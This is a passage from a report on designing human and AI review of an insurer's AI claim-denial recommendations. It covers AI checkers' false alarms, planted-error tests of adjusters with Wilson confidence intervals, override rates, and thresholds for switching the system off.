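Letting either adjuster overturn a denial protects claimants best, but it almost doubles the number of claims paid by mistake. Sending disagreements to a third person catches fewer wrong denials but avoids most of the mistaken payments. Both options at least double the amount of reading, so the insurer may want to reserve them for large claims and vulnerable claimants.

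Adding real adjusters would help less than the table suggests, because an ambiguous letter can mislead all of them. The second adjuster also adds little if she can see that a colleague has already approved the denial. She should get the file without the first adjuster's decision, and preferably also without the assistant's recommendation.

### AI models as checkers

A second AI model can read every file for much less than a second adjuster would cost. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93, so different models can catch different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, information Litvak had deleted from a paper. A summary also tends to hide omissions from an adjuster. Litvak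 didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by objecting to almost everything.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) measured false alarms. In 19 tasks, five models had to accept or reject an assistant's recommendation of a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as price and service. Half the recommendations were correct, and each of the others broke one requirement. The models always had the customer review that revealed the error.

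Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's trace, its account of how it had reached its answer. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a short summary, a step-by-step account, or a longer account in which the assistant also claimed to have rechecked the requirement in question. The researchers collected 4,551 usable judgments.

The models caught more than 99% of the errors, however detailed the account, so confident accounts did not lead them to accept bad work. But more detailed accounts led some models to reject more correct work.

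| Checking model | Correct work rejected, no trace | Correct work rejected, longest trace | Longest trace, with labelled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The models needed more evidence to accept any recommendation, good or bad, but were no worse at distinguishing between the two. Lowering the flagging threshold on an input screen has a similar effect.

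Part of the problem was that the reviews in the first two columns didn't show which restaurant they were about. About 60% of the stated reasons for rejecting correct work were complaints about this. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated those complaints, but longer traces still increased false rejections in the three models in the table. Gemma's rate, for example, rose from 5% to 30% with the names included.

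Of the insurer's 10,000 recommended denials, 9,500 are correct, so a rise in the false alarm rate from 5% to 30% would increase the number of false alarms from 475 to 2,850. Adjusters would have to read all of these, which defeats the purpose of an automated checker. Confidence ratings might not help sort them. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct work and 94.9 when it accepted it.

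Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, Chen and colleagues calculated that providing no trace led to 7 missed errors and 195 false alarms across the five models, while a detailed trace led to no missed errors and 300 false alarms. The detailed trace was therefore worthwhile only if a missed error was at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At the insurer, where wrong recommendations are much rarer, the ratio would have to be far higher.

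AI checkers can also rely too much on the information they are given. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program. When a note wrongly listed a necessary safety check as present, the share of real flaws the models detected fell by up to 19 percentage points. When a note wrongly listed a check as missing, accuracy didn't fall significantly, and the models often looked for the check and found it.

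The two studies' results may differ because one task was harder than the other. A restaurant review that complains about an $80 meal plainly contradicts a claim that the place is cheap, whereas finding a flaw in code takes several steps of reasoning. Insurance claims require both easy and hard checks. A checker might easily notice that a receipt has the wrong total but accept a false statement that the claimant had no extra cover.

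Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help in Liu and Gao's tests. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, though that gain could be due to chance.

For the insurer, this suggests giving the checker the claim file and the proposed decision but not the assistant's account of its own work. The checker should test each factual statement separately, with every document labelled by claimant, date and policy. The adjuster should see the checker's objections only after recording her own judgment. If the checker finds nothing wrong, she shouldn't see a green tick, because she might treat it as another reason to sign.

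### What the override rate shows

Many organisations can already count how often reviewers change the AI's answer. An organisation that also knows how often the AI is wrong can use this override rate to calculate an upper limit on the detection rate.

Suppose again that 500 of 10,000 recommended denials are wrong, and the adjusters overturn 100. Even if every change was right, they caught only 20% of the errors. If 40 of the changes were mistakes, they caught 60 errors, or 12%. A higher override rate doesn't prove that review is good either, since adjusters could overturn 500 correct denials and leave all 500 errors in place.

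People who reject AI advice are often mistaken. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they rejected its advice in 104 of these. Their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104.

To estimate the number of wrong recommendations, the insurer has to audit a sample of decisions, including denials that adjusters upheld. The EDPS gives the example of auditing 10% of decision logs. The auditors should decide each claim without seeing what the adjuster or the assistant concluded, or they may repeat the same mistake.

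In its checklist, the EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a bad system. If an automated system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises organisations not to use it until they have fixed it.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted-error test measures the detection rate directly. If the insurer plants 60 wrong recommendations in the adjusters' work and the adjusters catch 42, the detection rate is 70%.

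With only 60 errors, luck can change the result considerably. One standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate (0.7), *n* is the number of planted errors (60) and *z* is 1.96. The result is about 57% to 80%. Catching 168 of 240 would also give a rate of 70%, but with an interval of about 64% to 75%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many errors.

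The insurer therefore shouldn't use a small test to rank its staff. If ten adjusters each get six of the 60 errors, one who catches three has an interval of about 19% to 81%, so she could be among the best or the worst.

The overall detection rate also depends on which errors the insurer plants. Suppose the adjusters caught 28 of 30 statements that the letter plainly contradicted, but only 14 of 30 omissions, for an overall rate of 70%. If 80% of the assistant's real errors are omissions, the expected detection rate for real errors is only about 56% (0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 47%). The insurer should base the mix of planted errors on those found in audits and appeals, and report the detection rate for each type separately.

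A careful reviewer must be able to find a planted error. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, changed some of an AI's scores for teaching videos and tested whether 12 experts noticed. They excluded 8 of their 34 altered scores because experts disagreed about the right score or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. The experts had first rated the videos without AI. If one planted error and one correct score were picked at random, there was a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the planted error.

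### Planting errors safely

A test of human review must not cause a real wrongful denial. The safest test case is a closed claim with a new name, policy number and dates. Two senior adjusters should first decide the claim independently and reach the same answer. Someone then changes the assistant's recommendation or removes a fact from its summary, but leaves the evidence in the file. The insurer can put the altered claim through its normal review screen.

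The software should mark the case as a test in a place the adjuster can't see, and block any letter, payment or report to a fraud register. The insurer has to check that the block works before the first test. The EDPS accepts this kind of testing when it doesn't affect individuals or impair the reviewers' work. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance for auditing AI, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

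Adjusters should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. After each test, the software should reveal the answer, so adjusters also learn which errors they overlook. Holding the test in a separate session would be safer and simpler, but people usually try harder when they know someone is testing them.

Planted errors should also be rare. Han and colleagues made the AI wrong in a quarter of their cases because they thought participants would learn to distrust it if it were wrong half the time. An insurer should use far fewer errors, since people are more likely to overlook rare problems and a test with many errors would overstate how well its adjusters catch them. Suppose the insurer adds 60 planted errors and 150 correct recommendations to the 2,500 real denials in a three-month period. The share of wrong recommendations rises only from 5% to about 7%. At 12 minutes each,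 the 210 test cases take 42 hours.

### Correct answers wrongly changed

The 150 correct recommendations are included to measure how often adjusters make the opposite mistake, overturning a recommendation that was right. If they overturn nine, the false positive rate is 6%, with an interval of about 3% to 11%.

If adjusters review a year's 10,000 recommended denials with a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 6%, they rescue 350 valid claims and pay 570 invalid ones. Including the 150 valid claims they miss, that makes 720 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if the assistant had decided alone. Review is still worthwhile if wrongly refusing a claim is more than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly paying one (570 ÷ 350). Most claimants would probably say it is, though the insurer might weigh the two errors differently.

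Recording the adjuster's first judgment makes it possible to see how the assistant changed her mind. In the ear study, doctors with AI support corrected 384 wrong first diagnoses in 1,300 assessments and changed 46 right ones to wrong. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the doctor's correct first diagnosis, so bad AI advice does not explain all 46 changes. In Yan's experiment, trainees who judged first changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice, and a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of the cases with good advice.

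A test also needs a comparison without AI, because adjusters would make some of the same mistakes unaided. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on hiring software, recommends comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction linked to evidence. It suggests measuring decision time, corrections, the severity of errors, and whether people rely on the AI more for some groups than for others. The insurer could randomly assign closed claims to these three versions of its screen before choosing one.

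### A review procedure for denials

The insurer could combine these measures in the following procedure for every claim that the assistant recommends denying, in whole or in part.

1. **First judgment.** An adjuster qualified in travel insurance opens the doctor's letter, the policy wording in force and the list of cover the claimant bought. She sees neither the assistant's recommendation nor its summary. She records whether she would pay, deny or ask for more information, and cites the clause and passage that support her answer. The software doesn't pass this answer to the assistant, which might otherwise adapt its own.
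2. **Comparison.** The software shows the recommendation, with each factual statement beside its source, and any objections from the AI checker.
3. **Decision.** The adjuster makes her decision and gives a one-sentence reason, whether or not she agrees with the assistant. She can pay the claim without anyone else's permission.
4. **Second reader.** Another adjuster reads the original file if the first one switched from paying to denying after seeing the recommendation. She also reads large claims, claims from vulnerable people and a random sample of other denials. She doesn't see the earlier answers. If the two disagree, a senior adjuster decides.

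The second reader's main job is to check denials, because requiring a second signature only for payments would discourage adjusters from overruling the assistant. The insurer can control mistaken payments by auditing a sample afterwards.

In the back-surgery claim, the adjuster would read the doctor's letter first and record that she would pay. The assistant would then recommend denial and cite the January appointment. If she changed her mind, a colleague would read the file before any letter went out.

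Besides the assistant's usual log, the insurer records both of the adjuster's answers, her reasons, the time she spent, the documents she opened, any second reading and the result of any appeal. The ICO's guidance likewise calls for a log of overrides and the reasons for them. A quality team outside the claims department runs the tests and reports to senior management, so that the manager responsible for clearing the backlog doesn't also grade the reviews.

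The insurer should decide in advance which results would make it switch off the recommendations. No law or provider's policy described here sets these limits, so the figures below are examples.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Adjusters catch fewer than 42 of 60 planted errors in a quarter | Stop all recommendations to deny |
| Adjusters wrongly deny more valid claims with the assistant than without it on comparable files | Stop all recommendations to deny |
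| At least 21 of 250 audited recommendations are wrong, when 12 or 13 would be normal | Stop them until the insurer finds the cause |
| Paired tests show that a claimant's name affects the result | Stop them for the affected types of claim |
| An adjuster reports a recurring fault, such as outdated policy wording | Pause them for that policy on the same day |

The first limit suits an insurer that wants its adjusters to catch 80% of errors. If their true rate is 80%, they have about a 2% chance of failing the test. If it is 60%, they will fail more than 90% of the time. A team passes if it catches exactly 42 errors, but its interval of 57% to 80% is a good reason to test again soon. The insurer should also repeat the test before introducing a new model or substantially different policy wording.

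The insurer can realistically switch off the recommendations only if it can still process claims without them. The ICO suggests having a manual or partly manual process ready for this. Under this procedure, adjusters already decide every recommended denial from the original file, so they could keep doing the first step and skip the second. They would also have to read the valid claims that the assistant normally pays by itself, so the insurer needs enough trained staff to do that until the assistant works again.
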